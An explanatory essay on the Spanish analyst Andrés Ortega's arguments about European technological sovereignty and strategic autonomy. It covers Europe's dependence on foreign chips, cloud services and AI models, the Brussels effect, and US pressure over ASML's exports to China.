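# Andrés Ortega on European technological sovereignty and strategic autonomy in AI

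## Who Andrés Ortega is and what he means by sovereignty

Andrés Ortega Klein (Madrid, 1954) is a Spanish political analyst, journalist and novelist who writes about Europe's place in the technological contest between the United States and China. He argues that Europe led in parts of digital technology in the 1990s, lost that lead, and now depends on American platforms and Asian chips. He doubts that European regulation can make up for the industry Europe lacks, and looks instead to capital, talent, a real single market, public research agencies and continental-scale companies. His work is part of a wider debate about "technological sovereignty" that has occupied EU governments since about 2020. Artificial intelligence is part of that debate because it runs on chips and data centres, and Europe buys much of both from abroad.

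Ortega came to technology from politics. He studied political science in Madrid and international relations at the London School of Economics, then reported for the newspaper El País from London and Brussels and wrote columns and editorials for it. He ran the policy unit in the Spanish prime minister's office from 1994 to 1996 and again from 2008 to 2011. According to The Globalist's author page, *Andrés Ortega*, he was senior research fellow at the Elcano Royal Institute, Spain's main think tank on international affairs, from 2014 to 2022, working on technological change and global governance. The institute's biography, *Andrés Ortega*, lists books including *La razón de Europa*, on European integration, and *La imparable marcha de los robots* (2016), on the "unstoppable march" of robots. According to an Edgeryders interview profile, *On Digitalisation, Industrialisation and loss of jobs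 during transitions between systems*, he turned to technology as the real source of power around the time of the robot book. His latest essay, which Alonso (2026) reviewed in *El olvidado arte de estar a solas*, is about solitude in an age of screens.

Three texts carry most of his case on sovereignty:

- *European digital sovereignty* (2021), a column that Ortega wrote alone for Elcano, dated 13 July 2021.
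- *A Spanish-Dutch view on open European strategic autonomy* (2022), a paper of 11 February 2022 by Miguel Otero Iglesias, Ortega and Rem Korteweg, for Elcano and the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank.
- *The EU regulates, the US rules* (2024), a column that Ortega wrote alone for the Spanish policy site Agenda Pública, dated 7 June 2024.

Some of Ortega's earlier and parallel work helps explain his concepts. He first took up the word "sovereignty" in his column *Europe's 'sovereignty fever'* (2020). He then co-wrote *Autonomía estratégica europea e intereses de España* (2021) with six other Elcano researchers, and wrote *Industrializar la digitalización* (2022), a longer policy paper on industry and digitalisation, alone. Most of this work is short, and Ortega, a former policy planner, often states a diagnosis and leaves the reader to fill in the steps of the argument.

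### Sovereignty and autonomy

Technological sovereignty, used here interchangeably with digital sovereignty, is the ability of a state or union to decide for itself who makes its essential technologies, who supplies them and under what rules. Strategic autonomy is the capacity to act on one's own decisions in important fields without needing another power's consent. A state or union can have the right to decide and still lack the capacity to act, as Ortega's own example shows.

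The EU helped negotiate the nuclear deal with Iran. When the first Trump administration pulled out, the EU wanted to keep the deal alive and had every legal right to do so, but it eventually had to give way to Washington. Ortega calls this a lack of sovereignty. By the definitions above it is a lack of autonomy, since the EU had made its decision and could not carry it out. Ortega partly concedes this in the same column. French President Emmanuel Macron had described European sovereignty as the freedom to act and not be swept along by other people's decisions, as in the Iraq war of 2003, and Ortega remarks that "autonomy" might be the better name for this.

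The seven Elcano researchers drew the distinction more firmly. In the English version of their paper, *European Strategic autonomy and Spain's interests*, they treat autonomy as an instrument and sovereignty as an ideological principle tied to a people governing itself. Because no single European people exists yet, they advise against using the words as synonyms. By their test, the EU is autonomous if third parties cannot compel it to do what it does not want to do and it can start initiatives of its own. The choice of word was also diplomatic. France preferred to talk of sovereignty, Germany had long stayed close to the United States, and the researchers thought Spain was more comfortable with "autonomy".

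Ortega did not stick to the distinction. His 2021 column has "digital sovereignty" in the title, but in the text he qualifies it with "or at least autonomy" and then writes of Europe's need to be ["sovereign and independent, or at any rate more interdependent"]. Wanting more interdependence is consistent with wanting independence if the problem is that Europe needs American platforms and Asian chips more than their makers need anything from Europe. Becoming "more interdependent" would then mean giving those makers a reason to need Europe too.

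He had also tied sovereignty to the international reach of a country's companies. In 2020 he suggested that the EU should aim to have two firms among the world's ten largest before the European Commission's term ended. At the time it had none, and its highest-ranked firm, Volkswagen, was eighteenth. This is a poor measure of sovereignty, because Volkswagen could have climbed into the top ten without giving Europe any more control over its chips or data.

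Filer and Turrini (2025), in *Europe's digital sovereignty crossroads*, report that even a formal declaration on digital sovereignty at a Franco-German summit in November 2025 admitted that the terms still lacked clarity. They see the name as covering two competing aims: control over foreign suppliers, and resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and keep making choices. Ortega's texts lean towards resilience in passages on interdependence and towards control in passages on regaining Europe's "technological destiny".

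### Why two governments insisted on "open"

On 24 March 2021 the prime ministers of Spain and the Netherlands, Pedro Sánchez and Mark Rutte, published *Spain-Netherlands non-paper on strategic autonomy while preserving an open economy*. A non-paper is an informal document that governments circulate to advance a discussion. The pairing was unexpected because Rutte had been Sánchez's fiercest rival in the talks on the EU's pandemic recovery fund, as González (2021) noted in *Sánchez and Rutte defend a European strategic autonomy "without protectionism"*.

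Strategic autonomy began as a defence concept, but the two governments wrote that the pandemic had exposed "asymmetric dependencies" in many other sectors, where one side needs the other far more than it is needed. They wanted the EU to identify the most exposed sectors and respond in proportion, with more varied suppliers, strategic stockpiles, joint purchasing and some production at home. On AI, they asked for more investment within an ethical framework and a check of Europe's vulnerabilities. They saw autonomy only as a means to "operational sovereignty", the capacity to promote one's own agenda, though in practice the two are very close.

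The word "open" in "open strategic autonomy" is meant to calm two fears. Countries that depend on trade feared that autonomy would become a cover for tariffs and subsidies. Smaller and less wealthy EU members also feared, according to Arteaga and colleagues, that the benefits would go mainly to French and German industry. Under open strategic autonomy, trade stays open by default, and the EU seeks self-reliance only where dependence is dangerous.

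Molthof and Köbben (2022), in *How to 'open' Strategic Autonomy*, trace the phrase "open strategic autonomy" to speeches by the EU's trade commissioner, Phil Hogan, in the first half of 2020, and credit Spain and the Netherlands with pushing it. They judge that adding "open" won over sceptical member states but probably made the concept even more ambiguous. The European Commission sums it up as "open where we can, but autonomous where we must". Otero Iglesias, Ortega and Korteweg call this a good one-liner that doesn't explain how to find the point where openness ends.

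### Dangerous dependence and ordinary trade

In their paper, the three authors try to find that point by separating strategic dependencies, which affect the economic and political security of the Union, from valid international competition, which does not. From here on, "strategic dependency" means reliance on foreign suppliers for something that is both essential and hard to replace. Both conditions matter because Europe can import all of a trivial good without danger, and it can import an essential good safely enough if a dozen countries sell it.

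They cite the Commission, which had identified 137 products in sensitive sectors on which the EU depended, 34 of them with little possibility of diversification. For the other 103, about three quarters of the total, alternative suppliers existed or could be found, so the EU needed to sign new contracts more than it needed to build new factories.

The authors therefore argue for "controlled interdependence, not independence". They want the EU to buy from a range of suppliers and keep the positions in global supply chains that others cannot do without, rather than try to own whole chains. The Dutch company ASML is the obvious example of this. Ortega had praised it the year before for its unique machines, which cost €130 million each and print the tiny circuits on advanced chips.

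The authors list seven pitfalls on the way to open strategic autonomy, starting with protectionism. They write that the pursuit of autonomy "inevitably" tends towards it, whatever adjective is put before "autonomy". The EU was building up trade instruments that it could use on its own authority, many of them defensive, and each one invited accusations of protectionism and a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Molthof and Köbben make the milder claim that these instruments could become protectionist. They add that even if this never happens, trading partners may retaliate if they believe the EU is closing its market.

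The milder claim is easier to defend, because if "inevitably" were accurate, the three authors' own project, which includes a "robust industrial policy", would be bound to fail. Still, the pressure they describe is real, since any company facing stiff foreign competition has a motive to call its product strategic, and a government that wants to help it has a motive to agree. Only a published criterion would stop them, and the three authors call for common criteria without supplying any.

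Even without one, the distinction is easy to apply to a phone-charging cable. Many countries make cables, a new factory would take little time or skill to set up, and a shortage would annoy people without threatening anyone's security. Europe could import every cable it uses without losing any autonomy.

Cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power in someone else's data centres, is much harder. Filer and Turrini put the big American companies' share of the European cloud market at nearly 70%. These companies compete with one another, and customers can switch between them, but all of them answer to the same government. Diversifying among them therefore protects a European ministry against a bankruptcy or a price rise, but not against an order from Washington. Nobody can stockpile cloud services either, because they have to run continuously. The pause in American intelligence-sharing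 with Ukraine in 2025 made many Europeans think about this kind of cut-off. Filer and Turrini nonetheless warn that trying to exclude the American companies altogether may be a distraction.

The 2022 distinction classifies the cable correctly but does not clearly settle how to classify the cloud. It lacks a rule for which risk counts: that a supplier fails, or that the supplier's government interferes. "Controlled interdependence" could plausibly mean keeping defence systems and public registers with providers under European law and leaving most other uses to the market, but the authors do not say so.

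### From dependence to "vassalage"

By 2024 Ortega's language had hardened. In *The EU regulates, the US rules* he writes that Europe needs to free itself from the "technological vassalage" of the United States and, to some degree, of China. The phrase passes by in half a sentence. Put together from the rest of the column, the argument behind it runs roughly like this:

1. Europe relies on digital services for which it has no supplier of comparable weight. There is no European Google, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft.
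2. Washington limits what Europe may do with technology, including technology that Europeans developed.
3. European rules may spread across the world, but they do not change either of these facts.
4. Europe is short of the talent, capital, market size, defence industry and large companies that it would need to build alternatives.
5. Therefore Europe stands below the United States as a subordinate, and does not deal with it as an equal trading partner.

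The argument depends mostly on the second premise, because the others would also be true of a country that had simply fallen behind. Ortega supports it with only one example, the American limits on ASML's sales to China. The example is well chosen, because ASML holds the kind of indispensable position that the 2022 paper recommends, and Washington still influenced where its machines may go. But it is also ambiguous. The Dutch government issues the export licences and may have had its own security worries about China. If The Hague broadly agreed with Washington, the limits were a case of allies coordinating.

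Ortega's 2024 column also skips a step in moving from dependence on American companies to vassalage under the United States. In a 2020 column he wrote of "digital colonialism", and the version in The Globalist, *Europe's Sovereignty Fever*, calls the EU "de facto a digital colony" of big American data companies. Colonialism suited his point because, as he said then, Washington does not control Apple, Google or Amazon. A vassal, however, serves a ruler, so the 2024 argument needs the further claim that the American government can use those companies, or the threat of cutting off their services, to get its way. Ortega may well believe this, but he does not argue for it in the later column.

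Heavy trade alone does not make a country a vassal. A country can import all its coffee, for example, without being one. The seven-author paper provides a more useful test. Under that test, the EU would be a vassal only if Washington demanded something the EU did not want to do, and the EU complied because refusing would mean losing a technology it could not replace. If any of these conditions is missing, "dependence" or "influence" is the more accurate word.

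The Iran deal clearly meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because the pressure came from American sanctions and Europe's exposure to the American financial system, and hardly involved technology. ASML meets the first condition and perhaps the second.

A better possible example came after Ortega's column. Fernández (2026), in *Tecnología, geopolítica y soberanía*, reports that the EU postponed its "Tech Sovereignty Package" three times in early 2026, and that the press attributed this to American pressure to soften the effects on American platforms. *Defendendo a democracia e a soberania na União Europeia*, an article in the Brazilian journal CEBRI-Revista, argues more generally that the United States exploits Europe's technological dependence to extract changes in regulation. If both accounts are right, this is close to what Ortega meant. But postponing the package does not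 mean the EU gave in, and press reports of pressure do not establish that it acted for fear of losing a technology. The laws on digital markets, digital services and AI that Ortega himself lists in 2024 also count against the claim, because the EU adopted them knowing that American companies would bear much of the burden. "Vassalage" therefore seems too strong for the relationship as a whole, though it may fit particular episodes.

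The vocabulary has still spread. In a February 2026 document published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, the Spanish government warns of a new era of "digital colonialism". Morgan (2026), in *'Happy vassal' or 'strategic hedging'?*, uses the image to describe Europe's military reliance on the United States. Ortega's latest known statement on dependence on Washington is still his June 2024 column, but he has continued to write about technology. In his most recent known piece, published in Agenda Pública on 18 September 2026, he argues against a blanket ban on social media for minors and in favour of holding the platforms responsible.

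## Europe's dependence on foreign chips, platforms and AI

### The lead of the 1990s

In his 2021 column for the Elcano Royal Institute, Ortega begins his history of the decline in the 1990s, when Europe dominated the mobile phone industry and Finland's Nokia was a world leader in handsets. Europe also built personal computers and made 30% of the world's semiconductor chips. In 2000 EU leaders adopted the Lisbon Strategy, a plan to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge economy within ten years. Ortega calls the plan flawed because its intermediate targets were not compulsory and it lacked the money to reach them.

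Europe then "missed the boat" on the services and data businesses that grew up around smartphones after Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and these went to companies from outside Europe. By 2021 Europe imported almost all its mobile phones and depended heavily on American and even Chinese platforms. But Ortega adds that many European companies could not have got started without Amazon.

Ortega mistakenly writes that the Internet was invented at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there, a system of linked pages that he proposed in 1989. The Internet is the older network that carries those pages, and it grew out of research that the Pentagon funded. Ortega himself credits part of the Internet to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later in the same column. The correction strengthens his complaint that Europe does good basic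 research and then fails to get it "from the lab to the store", because the Web is a very good example.

Ortega's account of telecoms is harder to follow. He writes that Europe depends on others for 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, but also that Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson dominate 5G radio and core technology. His explanation is that their Chinese and South Korean competitors are cheaper. Even so, Europe kept much of its network equipment industry when it lost the handset business, which is a smaller loss than the column's title suggests (the EU "had it, but did not retain it").

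### Did Europe ever make 30% of the world's chips?

Estimates of Europe's dependence on foreign chips vary with whether they measure capacity or sales. Capacity is the number of silicon wafers, the thin discs from which manufacturers cut chips, that factories in Europe can process, whoever owns them. Sales are the revenues of companies with headquarters in Europe, wherever their factories are. An Intel factory in Ireland therefore adds only to European capacity, while a German company that has its chips made in Taiwan adds only to European sales.

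Ortega writes of "output", but his chart shows capacity. The best-known capacity figures come from a 2020 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. According to that report, Europe's share fell from 44% in 1990 to 9% in 2020, which would be consistent with a share of 30% at some point in the 1990s. But the trade journalist Paul van Gerven argues in *Europe's glorious semiconductor past doesn't exist* that this decline never happened. He points out that Intel's Pat Gelsinger quoted the 44% figure when Intel wanted European subsidies for new factories.

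Older data also make the 44% look doubtful. Phenomenal World (2023) cites an OECD report that gave Western Europe 17% of world chip production in 1982, against 50% for the United States and 30% for Japan. Production and capacity are not quite the same, but to reach 44% by 1990 Europe would have had to more than double its share in eight years, while Japan's industry was expanding rapidly.

European companies already had a small share of world chip sales in 1990. *Chinese Companies Hold Only 4% of Global IC Marketshare* (2022), by the market research company IC Insights, puts their share at 9% that year and 6% in 2021, while Japanese companies fell from almost half to 6%. Kleinhans (2021), in *The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe*, puts the EU industry's market share at around 10% for three decades.

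Ortega's figure of "less than 10%" for 2021 is sound. *Europe down to 7.2% of global chip production*, published by eeNews Europe, cites the European industry association's even lower capacity estimate for 2020. Ortega's 30% figure is much weaker and should not be used as evidence that Europe once had sovereignty in chips. According to Phenomenal World, European companies supplied only 30% of their own market in 1981, while American companies supplied 62%. Europe therefore depended on American chips before the decline Ortega describes, and mobile phones are better evidence for his historical account.

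### What the 20% target requires

Ortega also reports that the EU aims for a 20% share of the world chip market by 2030. The official target is measured by value, so a factory that makes many cheap chips contributes little to it. Because the world market is growing, the EU would have to more than double the value of its chip output to reach the target.

If the world chip market doubled from 100 to 200, Europe would have to quadruple its sales, from 10 to 40, to raise its share from 10% to 20%. Annemie Turtelboom, who led an official audit of the EU's chip policy, also spoke of roughly quadrupling capacity by 2030, as Belga reported in *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors*.

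The task looks harder with more recent market figures. In *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), its proposal for a second chips law, the European Commission puts world chip revenues at $701 billion in 2025 and expects them to reach $1.6 trillion in 2030. To go from a tenth of the 2025 market to a fifth of the 2030 market, European sales would have to grow more than four and a half times in five years, from about $70 billion to $320 billion.

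Nobody in an official position expects this. Turtelboom's audit, the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), judged the target very unlikely to be met and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7% for 2030. According to EUbusiness, that forecast started from 9.8% in 2022, so it still promised a small gain. The newest official estimate, in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), promises none if current policy continues:

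| EU share of the world total | 2023 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip revenues of EU companies | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Revenues across the whole supply chain, including machines, materials and design software | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| Wafer capacity of factories in the EU | 8.1% | 8.1% |

The Commission expects Europe's chip production capacity to rise by 30% between 2023 and 2030, and EU companies' chip revenues to rise from €50.5 billion to €85.1 billion. But other regions are growing at least as fast, and the extra money in the market is going to AI processors, which Europe hardly makes. Sales of these processors should grow by 18–29% a year up to 2030, against about 3% for most other chips. An annex to the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* attributes the AI boom more to rising prices than to rising volumes, and notes that carmakers and industrial customers account for 70% of the EU's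 chip revenues.

A region's market share also doesn't show which kinds of chips it can make. Engineers label chip generations in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Judith Arnal Martínez, in *¿Debe la Unión Europea dar la batalla*, reproduces figures for 2020 in which Europe made 6% of the chips in the oldest group, above 45 nanometres, and none below 10. Taiwan made 92% of the chips below 10 nanometres and South Korea made the rest. Europe could in principle raise its overall share substantially by selling more car chips and still import every advanced AI processor.

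### People, market and money

In his 2024 column, Ortega names five factors behind Europe's backwardness: the human factor, no genuine single market, no capital market (above all for venture capital), no sufficiently large European defence industry, and no European champions. The first three concern conditions any technology company would need, and he had already raised two of them in 2021.

Ortega argues that Europe trains its scientists and engineers well but trains too few, loses too many of them to the United States, and attracts few from elsewhere to replace them. He cites the nearly 70,000 French people living in California by 2017 and notes that the heads of IBM, Alphabet, Microsoft, Tesla and Nvidia all came from outside the United States.

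These examples show that the United States attracts foreign talent more clearly than they show that Europe is losing its own. None of the five executives is European: three come from India, one from South Africa and one from Taiwan. The French figure counts residents of every occupation. Ortega also mentions about 30,000 Chinese scholars and postdoctoral researchers in the United States, yet China still became a technological power. Emigration therefore can't be decisive by itself, though it may harm China less because China has far more science students.

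The evidence for a shortage of workers is better in the chip industry. The Commission's impact assessment cites a projection of 271,000 job openings by 2030, including those to replace people who leave, while the number of graduates entering the field grows by about 1% a year. By 2030, some 16,800 technical posts a year would go unfilled.

The rival explanation is that people leave because the jobs are elsewhere. Companies that design chips and pay others to manufacture them earn roughly half of the world's chip revenues, and EU companies earn less than 1% of that half. A young engineer who wants to design AI processors has few potential employers in Europe, so training more of these engineers would mostly supply American companies. The projected vacancies support Ortega's explanation for the chip industry Europe already has, but the rival explanation fits better for leading-edge work such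 as designing AI processors.

His second cause is the single market, in which goods, services, capital and people are supposed to move between EU countries as freely as within one. Ortega relies on *Much more than a market*, the 2024 report by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. Letta argues that the single market is a product of a time when the EU and the world were smaller and less integrated. He proposes adding a "fifth freedom", covering knowledge, to the existing four to boost research, innovation and education across the EU. The new freedom would do little, however, unless governments also removed the national rules that obstruct it.

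In the 2021 column Ortega had applied the same idea to data, arguing that Europe lacked a unified data market and that foreign technology companies were quick to exploit this "Balkanisation". He doesn't explain why fragmentation would favour them, since American companies face the same patchwork of national rules when they sell in Europe. The likely reason is that they have already grown large in one huge home market, so unlike a European start-up, they can afford lawyers for 27 more.

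Recent chip policy illustrates the fragmentation. The first Chips Act, which took effect in 2023, required national authorities to give chip factories the fastest treatment their own laws allowed, but it set no time limits. The Commission found that countries applied the rule inconsistently and that permits did not come significantly faster. Member states also provided most of the public money. The European Court of Auditors put the Commission's share at about 10% and noted that the Commission had no mandate to coordinate the rest.

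Market fragmentation does not easily explain Europe's loss of the handset business, because Nokia led the world when the single market was new and Europe lost its lead after another decade of integration. A more direct explanation is that phones became pocket computers, which gave the advantage to companies that were good at software and could attract other people's applications. Fragmentation does not easily explain the dependence on foreign chips either, since chipmakers sell to customers all over the world. It is most convincing as a cause for platforms and some kinds of AI, where a company needs many users or a lot of data close to home.

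The third cause Ortega gives is a shortage of venture capital, which is investment in young companies in the expectation that most will fail and a few will succeed. He argues that Europe's national markets are too small for it and that there is no common European one. The EU has no equivalent of Sand Hill Road, where many of Silicon Valley's investors have their offices, or of the Nasdaq stock exchange. American investors also treat a failed company as a lesson for the next one, while Europeans still tend to avoid the risk. So founders go to America for funding, and some stay, which adds to Europe's loss of talent.

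He gives no figures for any of this, but the Commission's 2026 assessment supports him on late-stage finance. It lists gaps in that finance among the barriers that stop European chip companies from turning prototypes into commercial products, and says that many promising ones get no further than a working, tested system. The companies and researchers the Commission consulted agreed.

Kleinhans attributes Europe's dependence on foreign chips to a lack of customers. Spending on chipmaking equipment in Europe was slightly lower in 2020 than in 2003, while the world total tripled. But he found that the big European chipmakers invested a similar proportion of their revenues to foreign companies in the same line of business, which suggests that a shortage of capital wasn't the cause. They made sensors, power chips and other products that gain little from the newest factories, so they didn't build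 any. On this view, Europe should fund chip design first, because a state-of-the-art factory would have hardly any European designs to manufacture.

Ortega is concerned with start-ups, not companies the size of Infineon, so this doesn't refute him. But it suggests that more capital would achieve little in advanced chips without buyers. The Commission has moved some way towards this view. It says its first Chips Act focused mostly on increasing supply, and it wants the second to do more to create demand.

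### AI in 2021 and in late 2026

The 2021 column gives AI only a few lines, and the evidence in them is now dated. Ortega cites an index by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that gave the United States 44.6 points out of 100, China 32 and the EU 23.3. The three scores add up to 99.9, so they are best read as shares of a fixed total. On the chosen measures, the EU was a little over half as strong as the United States, and its score could fall simply because the other two improved.

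He also cites the Asia Centre, a research group, for five things Europe lacked: abundant data, innovative entrepreneurs, talent, AI-friendly policies, and plentiful, well-targeted funding. Three years later, he included talent and funding among his own five factors, and his point about the single market is close to the Asia Centre's point about data. The Asia Centre's list omits computing power, which would probably be near the top of a similar list made in 2026.

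Europe is still behind in AI models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best downloadable ones are Chinese. Ramón Muñoz (2026) writes in *Europe does not want to depend on foreign technology* that no European company has matched the scale on which the United States and China built AI models, cloud platforms and data centres. Downloadable models reduce the dependence a little, because a European company can keep running a copy on its own servers whatever the developer or its government decides. It would still need someone else's newer versions to keep up.

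Cloud services offer no such protection, since the provider can stop them. Muñoz reports an estimate by the consultancy Oliver Wyman that 92% of Western data sits on American-owned infrastructure. "Western" presumably includes America's own data, so Filer and Turrini's figure of nearly 70% for the European cloud market is a better measure of Europe's dependence. The dependence goes well beyond the cloud. In January 2026 the European Parliament cited a figure that over four-fifths of the EU's digital technology comes from abroad, counting infrastructure and intellectual property as well as products and services. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, report that most EU governments had hesitated to discriminate against American suppliers, citing the lack of local alternatives. They say the Trump administration's hostility has since led even the most pro-American leaders to question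 how reliable the United States is.

The Commission expects demand for data-centre capacity in the EU to quadruple between 2025 and 2030, and the EU plans to invest heavily in "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. These would put more machines on European soil and under European law, which would help protect services from a foreign order to switch them off. But the Commission accepts that the EU will go on relying on foreign suppliers for the chips that train and run AI models, so each new centre will add to chip imports for some years. The Commission wants a first European plant that combines leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging, the assembly of several chips into one unit, and says that pilot production could come between 2030 and 2033.

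## Whether European rules can make up for missing technology

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and foreign companies want to sell to them. The EU can set the conditions for those sales, but Ortega doubts that this power can make up for the industry Europe lost.

### How the Brussels effect works

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University in New York, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread around the world although no foreign government has agreed to them. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, a review of Bradford's 2020 book, describes a process that runs roughly like this:

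1. The EU adopts a strict rule for products on its market.
2. A multinational company changes its product so that it can go on selling in Europe.
3. A separate version for other countries would cost more than it saves, so the company sells the European version everywhere. Bradford calls this the *de facto* effect.
4. The company then presses its own government for a similar law, since it already meets the standard and its competitors at home may not. If the government agrees, this is the *de jure* effect.

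Bradford names five conditions for this. The market must be large, and its regulators must be both able and willing to make strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, which usually means consumers. Europeans will keep buying their phones in Europe, whereas a bank can shift its trading to another country. Finally, the product must be "non-divisible", meaning a company can't cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

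How far EU rules spread abroad often depends on whether companies can easily make different versions of a product for different markets. Rules on chemicals and data protection have spread widely, but food safety rules have spread less because companies often adapt their products to local tastes anyway.

None of the five conditions requires Europe to make the product or be good at making it. Patrin finds the theory convincing but asks whether it is enough for the EU to be a mere regulator, a concern close to Ortega's.

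### "The EU regulates, but the U.S. rules"

Ortega was more hopeful about rules in January 2021, when the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act were still proposals. His column *China, the US and the EU*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, compared how each power was trying to restrain technology giants, whether its own or foreign. Beijing had stopped the stock-market launch of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance arm, and was regaining political control over companies it had let grow for years. Washington relied on existing competition law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, and was reluctant to break up companies whose AI research it needed to compete with China.

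The EU, unlike Washington, wanted new rules. Ortega thought the EU was unlikely to try to break up the American companies on its own, but he saw an industrial purpose in its proposals, which was "to open up spaces for its own companies". Bradford later classified the same three powers differently. According to Di Stefano, in *Tech Companies in the Digital Wars*, Bradford's *Digital Empires* describes an American model driven by markets, a Chinese one driven by the state and a European one driven by rights. Ortega's version makes failure easier to identify, because a rule meant to make room for European companies has achieved little if none of them use it.

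Otero Iglesias, Ortega and Korteweg were warier a year later in their 2022 paper for the Elcano Royal Institute and Clingendael. The fourth pitfall they list is expecting the Brussels effect to replace the EU's own efforts. They write that the EU can use this leverage only where it is "technologically prominent and competitive", and that it can't just provide the playground, set the rules and be the referee. By 2024 Ortega, writing alone, had summarized this as "the EU regulates, but the U.S. rules", adding that referees don't win games.

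The 2024 slogan is a separate claim from the 2022 paper's prediction about where European rules will have influence abroad. The slogan is about power, and it could be true even if every EU rule spread around the world.

### A world norm for phones Europe no longer makes

In 2024, Ortega gave the common charger as his example. Since the end of that year, EU law has required new phones, tablets and many other devices to have a USB-C charging port. Apple, the main holdout, switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023, more than a year before it had to.

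The case fits Bradford's conditions well. Apple could hardly give up the European market, and making a second iPhone with a different socket would have complicated its factories, repairs and accessories for no obvious gain. Ortega calls the law laudable, says the market had failed to achieve this, and observes that the law is becoming a global norm. He also notes that Europe no longer makes mobile phones. These remarks contradict the word "only" in the paper he co-signed two years earlier.

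The victory was fairly small, though. Most other phone makers already used USB-C, so the law mainly made one company switch. The EU also chose an existing connector, which an industry group with mostly American members had designed years before.

This suggests a weaker claim that the three authors could defend. A government with a large market can decide which existing products may be sold there, but deciding what the next connector or network can do takes engineers, most of whom work for companies that make such things. Europe still has that kind of influence in mobile networks, through Ericsson and Nokia. The charger rule made life more convenient for consumers but did not give Europe a phone industry, so it refutes the 2022 prediction but is consistent with Ortega's 2024 slogan.

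### ASML and the limits on its exports

Europe does have the technology to build chipmaking machines. ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and no other company sells them. ASML has Japanese competitors for an older generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV).

Chipmakers can't do without ASML, which needs a Dutch licence to export its advanced machines. It has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands also limited exports of some DUV machines, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. These were formally Dutch decisions, but the United States had pressed for them and had leverage because ASML depends on it. The United States claims authority under its export law over some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology, and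 ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, is much harder to describe as coordination between allies. It would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their countries' equipment.

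The Dutch government has objected to the US bill to curb ASML's sales. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might become unable to do any business in China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). If the bill passes, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The government still cooperates with Washington on chips. Sjoerdsma joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, in June, on the same trip that he lobbied against the bill, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

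As of 5 December 2026, the bill is close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, now backs a set of chip restrictions that committee members want in the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, includes the MATCH Act among them and describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. An earlier version banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission.

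China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year. JPMorgan estimates that the controls in the US MATCH Act would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, as reported by 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. ASML could survive that, but its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns of a slower harm, because the limits would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines sooner. Ortega wrote in 2024 that China was already making remarkable advances in this field. If both are right, Europe could lose the advantage of ASML's position sooner because Washington used it against China.

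Making indispensable machines has therefore not given Europe control over who buys them. In principle the Netherlands could respond by withholding EUV machines from American factories, which have nowhere else to buy them. But ASML would lose those sales and perhaps its American parts, and Europe, which depends on American AI processors, would be badly exposed to retaliation. The case is now stronger evidence for Ortega's view that Washington "rules" than it was when he wrote. It also creates a problem for his remedy, because more companies like ASML would give Europe more bargaining power but might leave it just as exposed to American export law.

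### Does regulation slow innovation?

Ortega mentions a "considerable debate" about whether too much regulation stifles innovation, but doesn't take a side. He cites the 2023 European Innovation Scoreboard, where the EU often came fourth on measures such as new doctorates and business processes. The ranking can't settle the debate because it doesn't show why the EU placed where it did. Regulation isn't among the five causes he gives for European backwardness, so he evidently thinks lighter rules alone wouldn't fix much.

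Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, puts more of the blame on regulation. His September 2024 report on European competitiveness, published three months after Ortega's column, describes a widening innovation gap with the United States and China, according to IE University's *Europe's Digital Dilemma*. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He objects that many of these laws dictate companies' behavior in advance to prevent harms that may never happen. The cost of complying is hardest on young companies, which have few sales to spread it over. Draghi is criticizing EU policy in general, not Ortega, and the two largely agree on capital and the single market.

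There is some direct evidence that European rules can hinder innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, drove out about a third of available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Most apps never find many users, but nobody can predict which ones will, so some of the missing apps would probably have been valuable.

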